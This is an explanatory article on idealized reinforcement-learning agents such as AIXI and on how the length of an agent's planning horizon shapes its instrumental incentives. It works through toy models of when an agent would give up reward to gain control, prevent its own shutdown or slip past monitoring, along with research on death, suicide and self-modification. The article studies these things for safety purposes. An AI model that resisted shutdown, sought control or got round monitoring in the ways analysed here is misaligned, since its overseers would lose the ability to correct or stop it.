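# Horizon length and instrumental incentives of idealized reinforcement learning agents

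## What are idealized reinforcement learning agents, and what is their horizon?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn by trial and error to collect reward. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward. It isn't told how to do its task, so it has to work out what to do next from the rewards so far. An idealized reinforcement learning agent is a mathematical model of such an agent with unlimited computation. It always picks the action with the highest expected future reward according to its beliefs. The best-known example is AIXI, which Hutter presents in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003).

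Any such agent needs a rule for how much of the future to count. It might add up the rewards of the next ten steps or of its whole life, or it might count all future rewards but give distant ones less weight. This rule is the agent's horizon or, more generally, its discount function. AI safety researchers are interested in it because several behaviours they worry about, such as resisting shutdown or accumulating resources, mostly bring reward later. An agent that gives later reward little or no weight might have no reason to do these things.

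### AIXI

At each step k, the agent performs an action a_k and then receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k from its environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action.

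If the agent knew exactly how its environment responds, finding the best policy would be an enormous search and nothing more. AIXI starts without that knowledge. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives the simpler ones more weight. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, the action at step k is:

```
a_k = argmax  Σ        max      Σ            …  max  Σ        (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ
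       a_k  o_k,r_k  a_(k+1)  o_(k+1),r_(k+1)   a_m  o_m,r_m

ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that outputs o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m
                 when its input is a_1 … a_m
```

The formula is easiest to read from the bottom up.

- Each program q is one hypothesis about the world, or world-model: feed it the agent's actions and it prints the observations and rewards that follow. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and every extra bit halves its weight, so a program three bits longer than another counts for an eighth as much.
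- Steps 1 to k−1 have already happened. A program that gets any past observation or reward wrong drops out of the sum, and this is all the learning that AIXI does.
- The bracket (r_k + … + r_m) is the total that the agent maximizes. It holds every reward from now until the end of the agent's life, each with the same weight.
- The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs make up a procedure with the name expectimax. At each "max" the agent takes its best action, and at each "Σ" it averages over what the environment might do, using the weights ξ. The calculation starts at step m and works backwards. Because the agent will see o_k before it has to choose a_(k+1), the result is a branching plan with a best reply to every turn of events.

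More generally, a universal agent is one that plans like this over a mixture of all environments in some very large class.

The agent plans perfectly, but only relative to its beliefs. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds, in each of which the first action decides whether the agent gets reward 1 or reward 0 at every later step. The action that leads to reward 1 in one world leads to reward 0 in the other, so no agent can do well in both. Leike showed that an unlucky choice of starting weights makes AIXI misbehave drastically.

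Nobody can build AIXI, since no computer can evaluate a sum over all programs. Leike proved that no procedure can even make guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's choices, though such procedures exist for policies that fall short of the optimum by some small amount. AIXI is still useful for studying incentives. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that equations let researchers describe kinds of harmful behaviour, and designs that avoid them, before anyone builds the systems. Idealized agents also make incentives easier to study because they never miss a plan that would increase their expected reward under their beliefs, whereas a real program may fail to resist shutdown because it hasn't worked out that it could. An idealized agent's behaviour follows from its rewards, beliefs and horizon, and researchers can change the horizon while holding the other two fixed.

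The idealization also leaves out the computer that runs the agent, which will matter for shutdown. AIXI is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike notes that this is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often false for agents in the real world, where the environment contains that computer.

### Ways to limit concern for the future

With a fixed lifetime m, the agent at step k counts the m−k+1 rewards that remain, so its horizon shrinks with each step. Hutter also considers a moving window, where the agent maximizes the sum of the next h rewards at every step. In his example, the agent plays a series of chess games and is rewarded only for a win, at the end of each game. If the window is much longer than a typical game, the agent performs as well as if it counted all future rewards. With a window of one step, it plays very badly, and Hutter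 thinks it would still play very badly if the rewards also reflected the number of pieces on the board.

Another option is to divide time into episodes, which are bounded runs of steps such as single games. Hutter treats the separation between episodes as a fact about the environment, meaning that nothing the agent does in one game affects the next. The choice of horizon then doesn't matter, provided it is at least as long as an episode. A designer can also put the boundary into the agent's objective, so that the agent maximizes the reward of the current episode and gives no weight to anything afterwards. This doesn't guarantee that the agent's actions have no effect on later episodes.

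The most common choice in practice is geometric discounting, which multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each further step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. One motivation Hutter mentions is that the agent may not survive to collect later rewards. If it has probability γ of surviving each step, it has probability γ^k of surviving the k steps until a given reward.

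Leike's notation covers most of these cases at once. Give the reward at each step t a weight γ_t, where the weights are never negative and have a finite sum. Write Γ_t for the tail sum, which is all the weight from step t onwards. The value of a policy at step t is then the expected discounted reward, divided by the tail sum:

```
V_t = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) r_(t+2) + … ]

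Γ_t = γ_t + γ_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) + …
```

The division only rescales the value, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the value. A fixed lifetime is the case where γ_t is constant up to step m and zero afterwards. Geometric discounting sets γ_t = γ^t. The moving window does not fit this scheme because the weight of a given reward changes when the window reaches it. An agent using such a window can therefore depart from its own earlier plan, which is called time inconsistency.

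An agent with a hard horizon H ignores any reward after H steps. Agents that choose their actions only for the next step, the next few steps or the current episode are myopic. Hutter never settled how far AIXI should look ahead, and called the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

### Time-scale and effective horizon

Strictly speaking, an agent with discount factor γ = 0.99 has an infinite horizon, since no future reward has weight zero. Two common ways to estimate a finite horizon for it give quite different answers.

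The first measure of the horizon is the time-scale, 1/(1−γ), which is the total weight of all steps from the present onward if the present step has weight 1. For γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, though steps beyond that point still carry 37% of the total weight.

The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps k after which at most a small chosen fraction ε of the weight remains, meaning Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t ≤ ε. Under geometric discounting this ratio is γ^k, so the effective horizon is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 459 steps.

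| γ | Time-scale (steps) | Weight left after one time-scale | Effective horizon at ε = 0.01 (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 4,603 |

Leike proves that if two policies behave identically until the effective horizon and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their values differ by at most ε, even if the policies diverge completely afterward. For γ = 0.99, everything after step 459 can therefore change the value by at most 0.01.

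A discount factor below 1 shrinks the weight of distant rewards without eliminating it, so those rewards can still determine what a maximizing agent does. If two actions bring exactly the same reward for the first 459 steps, the agent chooses between them based on later rewards, which carry the last 1% of the weight. It will act on a difference of 0.01, or even a billionth. A hard horizon prevents this by giving no weight to rewards beyond it.

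The effective horizon can also change during an agent's life. It shrinks in proportion to the steps that remain if the agent has a fixed lifetime, and grows if the discount weights fall off as a power of time. For γ_t = 1/t² and ε = 0.01, it is roughly 99 times the agent's current age, so about 990 steps at step 10 and 99,000 at step 1,000. Hutter finds some appeal in horizons that lengthen with age, and remarks that people aged k years seldom plan much more than k years ahead. A discount function like this is a poor choice for anyone hoping to make an agent safe by keeping it short-sighted, because an agent that looks short-sighted early on will not stay that way.

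### Instrumental incentives

An agent has an instrumental incentive to cause an outcome when the outcome earns no reward itself but leads to more reward later. A student who wants to be a doctor has an instrumental incentive to pass chemistry.

The classic argument that capable AI systems would share a set of such incentives comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He calls them drives, and means by this tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His running example, in the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that summarizes the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Its drives, with the reason for each, are roughly these:

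- It will improve itself, because a more efficient algorithm makes it better at chess for the whole of its future.
- It will make its goals explicit and its choices consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will burn fuel driving in circles.
- It will protect its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. If someone gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, it would work against its original goal from then on.
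- It will protect itself, since a robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess.
- It will acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because more of these help with almost any goal.

Omohundro's robot wants to play chess, whereas AIXI maximizes a reward signal, but most of the reasons carry over if one reads "reward" for "games of chess". (The change matters more for reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that delivers its reward.)

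Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Hibbard prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions".

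*AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes a weaker version of Omohundro's thesis, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, from a stronger one, that it very likely would. The case study finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the weaker claim. Whether the stronger claim holds depends on details of the design that the general argument leaves out, including the horizon.

Every reason in Omohundro's list, except the one about consistency, depends on what happens after the present step. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation likewise assumes that the agent has a goal that "extends some way into the future". An agent with a hard horizon of one step doesn't meet that condition. It counts only the current reward, so it loses nothing it counts if it is switched off after that reward arrives. This raises the question of whether caring less about later reward removes the drives.

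Bostrom's footnotes include one case where discounting may weaken an instrumental incentive and one where it need not. In the first, he lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligence without rivals might not bother to develop some technology. In the second, he considers an agent that discounts future resources exponentially and expands through space by launching probes. Discounting need not make this agent stop expanding. Resources that arrive in the far future are worth almost nothing today, but so are the resources spent on a probe launched a hundred million years from now. Discounting penalizes the delay between spending resources and collecting the return, and some instrumental actions bring returns quickly.

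An agent with a short horizon isn't necessarily stupid, because how much weight it gives to later reward is separate from how far ahead it can predict. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He may know that he will be in pain next Tuesday, and his predictions and planning can be flawless, but he doesn't count that pain when he decides what to do.

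A short horizon also doesn't limit how much past data the agent learns from. Hutter analyzes a version of AIXI that maximizes only the next reward as it predicts a sequence of bits one at a time. Its horizon is a single step, yet it weighs its hypotheses against everything it has seen since step 1. Hutter shows that if some program can print the sequence, the agent makes only finitely many mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least one wrong program. Such an agent could have a detailed and accurate model of the next hundred years, and it would have every reason to use that model if it were rewarded today for a good forecast.

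## When does it pay an agent to give up reward now for control later?

Most instrumental actions require an agent to give up some reward. A chess robot isn't playing chess while it hoards spare parts or disables its off switch, and the attempt might fail. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts theorems by Thornley about agents that try to control their own shutdown button even when they must give up something to do so, an incentive that patience can strengthen. How patient an agent must be for such an action to be worthwhile depends on how long the preparation takes, how much reward it gives up in the meantime, how likely the plan is to work, and how much better off it is afterwards.

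A small model, which is an original illustration and not a published result, makes this trade-off exact. An agent earns a reward of r per step at its ordinary task. Under the full-time plan, it instead stops working for d steps to prepare, and earns nothing during that time. With probability p the preparation succeeds, and the agent earns a higher reward R at every step from then on. If the preparation fails, the agent never earns anything again.

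### Stopping work to prepare

Scale the discount weights so that they add up to 1, and let w be the share that falls on steps after the preparation. In Leike's notation, w is Γ_(t+d)/Γ_t. The comparison is then short:

```
keep working:   r
prepare:        w · p · R

The plan pays if  w > r/(pR).

Geometric discounting:   w = γ^d,        so  γ^d · p · R > r
Hard horizon H > d:      w = (H − d)/H,  so  H > d · pR/(pR − r),  if pR > r
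Hard horizon H ≤ d:      w = 0,          so the plan never pays
```

If r = 0.5, R = 1 and d = 1,000, the agent goes without reward for 1,000 steps and then earns twice its original reward per step. If success is certain, preparing is worthwhile only when more than half of the weight the agent places on reward over time falls after the preparation. Under geometric discounting, this requires γ above about 0.99931, a time-scale of about 1,443 steps. A hard horizon must exceed 2,000 steps, because the agent needs 1,000 steps at double reward to make up for the 1,000 steps with none.

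With p = 0.6, the average reward after the preparation is 0.6 per step, only slightly more than the 0.5 the agent already gets. Preparing is then worthwhile only if the time-scale exceeds about 5,485 steps, or the hard horizon exceeds 6,000. At p = 0.5 or below, no horizon is long enough. A longer horizon makes the wait matter less, but the average reward afterwards is still no higher than the certain 0.5 per step the agent would give up.

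Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on the agent's current reward. If rewards can't exceed 1 and the agent already receives 0.99 per step, even a plan that is certain to succeed is worthwhile only if the agent's time-scale is at least about 99,500 steps. An agent that does nearly as well as possible has little to gain from more control, unless it expects to lose what it has.

Both thresholds grow roughly in proportion to the delay. If the agent could double its income after only 10 steps of preparation, a time-scale of 15 steps or a hard horizon of just over 20 would be enough. A designer therefore can't call a horizon short without some idea of how quickly the agent could gain control.

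*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a similar structure. Its agent, AIμ, plans like AIXI but already knows its environment. At every step it could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which took six steps in a row with no reward on the way. With γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the 4 and collected 792 over 200 steps. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always went for the 1,000 and collected 33,000.

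At γ = 0.5 the agent wavered between the two policies, although a perfect planner would switch at a γ of about 0.36. Lamont and colleagues think the wavering was probably due to errors in the agent's estimates of the value of its options, which it made from random samples.

### Preparing on the side

The full-time plan is expensive because the agent gives up its whole income. Suppose instead that it keeps working while it prepares, at a cost of c = 0.01 per step, or 2% of its income, and that success is certain. Compared with simply working, this part-time plan loses c during the preparation and gains R − r at every step afterwards:

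```
The plan pays if  w · (R − r) > (1 − w) · c,  so  w > c/(R − r + c).
```

With r and R as before, w only has to exceed 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. A time-scale of about 255 steps is enough, so the agent will start a plan that takes almost four times that long. At the threshold, 98% of the weight lies on steps where the agent loses 0.01 and 2% on steps where it gains 0.5, so the weighted loss and gain cancel out.

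A hard horizon must still exceed 1,020 steps for preparation to increase the agent's total reward. The agent prepares for 1,000 steps, giving up 10 units of reward, and then needs 20 more steps to make up that loss.

The gap between 255 and 1,020 arises because a geometric discount gives some weight to every future reward, so a plan can be worthwhile after any delay if the agent gives up little enough reward to prepare. If it gives up only 0.0001 per step, the required time-scale falls to about 118 steps, and if it gives up nothing, any γ above 0 is enough. If a hard cut-off falls at or before the end of the preparation, the agent counts none of the plan's gains, however little reward it gives up.

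Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes an agent that runs indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, so it never spends effort on new capabilities that would increase its reward only after more than N steps. Holtman expects this to make the agent's actions easier for overseers to interpret. He also expects mistakes in the reward function that concern only the far future to do no immediate harm. If people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

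A single figure for a geometric discounter's horizon can mislead. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 can't or won't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. He measures the effective horizon at ε = ½, which gives 14 steps. That measure is right for the full-time plan with certain success, which requires half of the discount weight to lie after the preparation. Plans that give up less reward per step require a smaller share, so the relevant horizon is longer. The same agent would prepare for 100 steps to raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 per step if preparing reduced its reward by less than 0.003 per step.

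A low chance of success may not deter the agent either, because what it loses by failing can matter more than how likely it is to fail. The agent loses everything if the full-time plan fails, but suppose that it is only left with its old income if the part-time plan fails. A part-time plan with a 10% chance of success is then worthwhile at a time-scale of about 559 steps, or with a hard horizon above 1,200.

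A tail and a cut-off also lead to different choices when the later gain comes only once. In a toy environment from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button brings +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next, so not pressing it means giving up 1 now to avoid losing 10 later. An agent makes this trade if it gives the next episode a weight γ above 0.1, whereas an agent that counts only the current episode presses the button. The post uses not pressing as a stand-in for deception, on the view that a deceptive agent sacrifices reward now for reward later.

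### Rewards without an upper limit

So far R has been at most 1. Without a limit on R, geometric discounting can't rule out giving up reward now for control later, because a large enough reward makes up for any γ above 0. At γ = 0.99, the full-time plan is worthwhile if R exceeds about 11,600 per step. At γ = 0.5, the required R has 301 digits but is still finite. A huge reward can also make up for a tiny chance of success, because only the product pR enters the inequality.

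*The Doubling Box* describes a sealed box whose contents double in value every day until its immortal owner opens it. For an owner with γ = 0.9, waiting one more day always multiplies the discounted value by 1.8, so the owner never opens the box and gets nothing. The post points out that for any discount function that never reaches zero, some growth rate outweighs it. Under geometric discounting, any daily growth factor above 1/γ is enough.

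With a hard horizon, by contrast, raising the reward R lowers the required horizon H towards the preparation time d but never below it. An agent whose horizon is no longer than the preparation therefore ignores the reward, however large it is.

An upper limit on rewards discourages a geometric discounter from giving up reward now for control later only if the agent already earns a substantial fraction of the maximum. In the experiment by Lamont and colleagues, the large reward was 250 times the small one. At γ = 0.6 the agent's time-scale was 2.5 steps, yet it worked six steps for the large reward every time.

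The table collects the cases. Unless a row states otherwise, r = 0.5, R = 1, d = 1,000 and success is certain.

| Plan | Share of weight needed after the preparation | Time-scale must exceed (steps) | Hard horizon must exceed (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 50% | 1,443 | 2,000 |
| Full-time, p = 0.6 | 83% | 5,485 | 6,000 |
| Full-time, p ≤ 0.5 | 100% or more | never pays | never pays |
| Full-time, r = 0.99 | 99% | 99,500 | 100,000 |
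| Full-time, d = 10 | 50% | 15 | 20 |
| Full-time, R = 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 69 | just over 1,000 |
| Part-time, c = 0.01 | 2% | 255 | 1,020 |
| Part-time, c = 0.01, p = 0.1, failure harmless | 17% | 559 | 1,200 |
| Part-time, c = 0.0001 | 0.02% | 118 | just over 1,000 |

### What the model leaves out

Longer preparation gives overseers more chances to discover an agent's plan. Suppose that preparation takes 1,000 steps, each step carries a 0.1% risk of discovery, and discovery permanently ends the agent's reward. The agent then has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of completing the preparation. Its expected reward per step afterwards is at most 0.37, below the 0.5 it would get by working, so neither the full-time nor the part-time plan beats working at any horizon. The risk acts like a second discount factor, except that the agent can avoid it by not pursuing the plan. Good monitoring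 can therefore deter even a very patient agent, provided that discovery does end its later reward and that it has no faster or better-hidden plan.

The model also assumes that the agent knows d, p and R. AIXI would have to infer them, and doing so can mean giving up reward. Hutter cites results on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. In these problems, an agent that plans perfectly given its beliefs can get stuck with an inferior option for any γ below 1. A short-sighted agent might therefore never learn that a route to control exists, though the same inequality also applies to long experiments and other useful projects.

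The agent in the model decides only once, but letting it reconsider at every step changes nothing under geometric discounting or a hard horizon. This is because if the plan is worth following at all, it is best to start immediately, and the plan looks better with each step as the remaining delay shrinks. Reconsidering does matter if waiting increases the reward. In an example of Hutter's, the agent collects a single reward of (k−1)/k if it first takes a certain action at step k. With a moving window of two steps, it always finds it slightly better to wait one more step, so it never collects anything.

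*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes this kind of inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. Lamont and colleagues produced it with hyperbolic discounting, under which an extra step of delay matters much more for close rewards than for distant ones. At one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more before setting off for the large one, so it never set off.

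It would be unwise to rely on an agent's time inconsistency for safety. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its discount function is time-inconsistent, so such an agent could plan for its own future changes of mind.

An agent whose horizon grows with age can also come to accept a plan it used to reject, without being inconsistent. One discount function that Hutter considers gives step k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)). At age k, the agent has a share k/(k+d) of its remaining weight beyond the d steps of preparation. Starting the full-time plan becomes better than never preparing after step 1,000, though the agent does best to wait until about step 2,400. The part-time plan with c = 0.01 becomes better than never preparing after step 20. Lamont and colleagues observed such a switch with a similar discount function. Their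 agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, went back and forth for a while, and then always pursued the large one.

The best length of preparation can also grow with the agent's lifetime. Hutter describes an agent that can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work, and gets a reward of 1 only on each day of holiday. If the agent lives for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. If it lives for 10,100 days, it does best to work for 100 days first. If its lifetime is infinite and it doesn't discount, it can always gain by working a little longer before it stops, so it works forever and gets no reward.

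## Does a longer horizon make an agent resist being switched off?

An agent that prevents its own shutdown makes the same kind of trade as one that prepares for later control, but the trade can be worthwhile even if the agent ends up no better off than before, as long as it would lose something by being shut down.

Suppose that people will switch an agent off t steps from now, and that the agent would otherwise earn a reward of r at every step. It can prevent the shutdown by giving up k units of reward today. The condition for doing so, which is again an original illustration, compares k with everything the shutdown would take away:

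```
Loss from shutdown:   γ^t·r + γ^(t+1)·r + …  =  γ^t · r/(1−γ)

Preventing it pays if
  geometric discounting:   γ^t · r/(1−γ) > k
  hard horizon H > t:      (H − t) · r > k
  hard horizon H ≤ t:      never, if k > 0
```

With r = 0.5, t = 10 and k = 1, prevention is worth 0.001 at γ = 0.5, 1.74 at γ = 0.9 and 45 at γ = 0.99. The agent starts to resist near γ = 0.87, which corresponds to a time-scale of about 8 steps. The table shows the most reward that various agents would give up now to prevent a shutdown, again with r = 0.5.

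| Agent | Shutdown in 1 step | Shutdown in 10 steps | Shutdown in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| γ = 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.74 | 0.0001 |
| γ = 0.99 | 49.5 | 45 | 18 |
| H = 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| H = 50 | 24.5 | 20 | 0 |

A longer horizon strengthens the agent's incentive to prevent shutdown, however distant the shutdown is, unless it lies beyond a hard cut-off. A short horizon greatly weakens the incentive to prevent a distant shutdown, but has little effect when the shutdown is imminent and the agent can prevent it by giving up little reward. At γ = 0.5, the agent would give up a full step's reward to stop a shutdown one step away. If prevention takes only 0.01 of a step's reward, any γ above about 0.02 is enough for the agent to prevent the shutdown.

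An agent that doesn't resist a distant shutdown may still resist as it gets closer. Suppose that prevention still works one step before the shutdown and requires giving up 1 unit of reward whenever it is done. An agent with γ = 0.7 won't make that trade ten steps ahead, when prevention is worth 0.05 to it, but will at the last step, when prevention is worth 1.17. The threshold for resisting at some point is then γ = 0.67, compared with 0.87 for resisting ten steps ahead. An agent with a moving window of five steps likewise ignores the shutdown at first and resists when it is two steps away. Long notice therefore helps only if the agent can no longer stop the shutdown by the time it has enough incentive to try. Operators might arrange this by making the decision irreversible well before it takes effect.

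Shortening the horizon does not remove the incentive to resist shutdown if the shutdown comes before the reward for the current action. In that case t = 0, and even an agent that counts only its next reward loses r.

An agent whose horizon grows with age becomes more inclined to resist shutdown as it gets older. With Hutter's weights of 1/(n(n+1)), and again r = 0.5, k = 1 and ten steps' notice, the agent lets the shutdown happen during its first five steps and prevents it from step 6 onwards. By step 100, it would give up about 46 units of reward to stay on. An agent with a fixed lifetime becomes less inclined to resist as its last step approaches, because it has less reward left to lose.

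### When shutdown is only a risk

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a set-up of Thornley's in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. The probability of shutdown is g if the agent leaves the button alone and f if it tries to prevent pressing, so the loss in the condition above is multiplied by g − f. If there is a 10% risk of shutdown ten steps ahead and prevention would remove it entirely, an agent with γ = 0.99 would still give up 4.5 units of reward to prevent it, while an agent with γ = 0.9 would give up only 0.17.

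Thornley assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button. This amounts to setting k to zero, so there is no threshold for a patient agent to cross. The agent prevents the shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on, and causes it if it expects to do better switched off.

The horizon matters most when a small risk of shutdown recurs at every step. If there is a 1% chance of shutdown after each step, removing that risk for good is worth 24.9 to an agent with γ = 0.99, 0.41 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.5. The agent with γ = 0.99 therefore values removing the risk about 2,500 times as much as the agent with γ = 0.5. When the shutdown is certain and one step away, the ratio is about 100.

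### Death as missing probability

So far we have assumed that an agent gets no reward once it is off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that, for AIXI, this follows from the mathematics.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print observations and rewards, and some programs stop printing. A program might run forever without producing its next output, and no general procedure can identify all such programs and remove them. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for what it will see next can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call a distribution with this defect a semimeasure. If AIXI gives probability 0.6 to one percept (an observation together with its reward) and 0.3 to the only other one, then 0.1 is missing. Written out, the shortfall after a given history and action is:

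```
L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action),  summed over every possible next percept e
```

Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at this step, where dying means that it sees and does nothing more. This fits their definition of an agent as a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the rule can't return an action, so the interaction halts.

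A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. Any environment with missing probability, which represents the chance of death, can be converted into this form by assigning the missing part to a "death percept" that has reward 0 and repeats at every later step. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because a history that breaks off and an endless run of zeros both add nothing further to the sum of rewards. AIXI therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although its design doesn't specify that reward, and it needs no explicit concept of death to do so.

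Death in this sense is permanent, so a pause needn't count as death. AIXI's time is measured in steps of interaction rather than hours. If people switch it off for a year and then restart it with its history intact, the next percept still arrives one step later. AIXI has an incentive to prevent such a pause only if it expects lower rewards afterwards or doubts that anyone will restart it.

### The reward range and the direction of the incentive

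In standard reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because every policy gains or loses the same amount. This fails when an agent can die, since the constant reaches it only while it is alive. Martin and colleagues proved what follows for AIμ, the version of AIXI that already knows its environment:

- If rewards are never negative, AIμ won't take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above zero.
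- If rewards are always negative and such an action is available, AIμ will take it.

Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 thus turns being switched off from the worst possible outcome into the best. The agent changes from self-preserving to suicidal, even though the task and the ranking of better and worse performance stay the same.

Neither theorem restricts the discount weights. Both cover an agent that counts only its next reward, because an agent that dies at this step doesn't receive the reward for its current action. The horizon comes in through the size of what is at stake. Let d be the value the agent assigns to each step it spends switched off, which for AIXI is zero. The gain from preventing a shutdown becomes:

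```
γ^t/(1−γ)  ×  (r − d)
```

The left-hand factor depends on the horizon and the timing, and it is positive for any γ between 0 and 1. The right-hand factor, which depends on the reward range, determines whether the agent prefers to be on or off. A longer horizon therefore strengthens the incentive without changing its direction. An agent that earns −0.5 per step would give up exactly as much to arrange its own shutdown as an agent that earns 0.5 would give up to prevent one, and a longer horizon increases that amount for both.

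This clean split holds only if r − d keeps the same sign throughout. Suppose an agent would earn −1 at each of the next ten steps and +1 at every step after that. It prefers immediate shutdown if γ is below about 0.933 and prefers to stay on if γ is higher, so the horizon also determines the direction of the preference.

Positive rewards don't make an agent avoid every risk of death either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the agent can take a safe reward of 1 at each step, or try for a reward of 2 with an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. At γ = 0.5, always choosing the safe reward is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the risky reward were 3, the agent would take the risk at any γ below 0.5 and play safe at any γ above it. A short-sighted agent is more willing to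 risk its own existence, which makes it less likely to resist shutdown but also less careful with expensive equipment.

Setting d equal to r would make the agent indifferent to shutdown at any horizon, but r isn't constant in practice. The agent resists shutdown if d is slightly too low and seeks it if d is slightly too high. A long horizon multiplies either error. At γ = 0.99, a mismatch of 0.01 per step adds up to 1 unit of reward.

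Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using a suicidal agent's incentive to destroy itself as a tripwire (a mechanism that shuts down an AI system when it crosses some limit). If the agent's rewards were always negative, it would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of continuing to improve itself. Other tripwires require a designer to specify a condition and enforce it against an agent that may find ways around it. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. If the agent expected people to restart it, it would also have an incentive to stop them, and a longer horizon would strengthen that incentive.

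### How survival affects the agent's beliefs

AIμ knows how dangerous its environment is, but AIXI has to estimate this from experience, which is biased because it includes only the steps AIXI survived. Suppose the true environment carries a 10% chance of death at every step. AIXI also considers a safe version of the same environment, in which the probabilities of all percepts are scaled up to add to 1. Each time AIXI survives a step, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis relative to the safe one is multiplied by 0.9. After 20 steps it is 12% of its starting value, and after 50 steps 0.5%.

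Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and a dead agent can't learn from it. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent's shift in belief away from this hypothesis never reverses, and that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on the path it actually takes goes to zero, however dangerous the environment is.

AIXI doesn't necessarily come to believe it is indestructible. In another of their examples, the agent can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never survives a step that would be risky under the dangerous hypothesis, and its experience favours neither hypothesis. It can therefore believe indefinitely that jumping would kill it.

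If operators have a small chance of switching AIXI off at each step whatever it does, a long life will convince it that they won't, and it will give up less and less reward to prevent shutdown. If they would switch it off only for actions it never takes, its survival gives it no evidence that they wouldn't, so the threat can still deter it. A longer horizon multiplies the effect of any remaining risk AIXI estimates, but it can't create an incentive to resist shutdown if that estimate is zero.

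### Agents whose code is part of the world

A physical agent can also end when something changes its program. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, modelled agents based on AIXI that can rewrite their own code, in environments that can read it. They compared agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or new knowledge. These agents are mortal because they might change their code so that they can no longer pursue their objectives.

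The Simpleton Gambit tests how agents treat their own survival. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, an agent is offered an extremely high reward, more than it could get in any other way, if it changes itself into something that can only ever repeat a default action. An agent that maximizes utility accepts, and ends up with very little if it was wrong about the reward. So a reward-seeking agent doesn't value survival for its own sake and will give it up for enough reward. How much reward is enough depends on the horizon. If rewards can't exceed 1 and the agent earns 0.5 per step, an agent with γ below 0.5 will accept a single reward of 1 followed by nothing. At γ = 0.99, the single reward would have to exceed 50.

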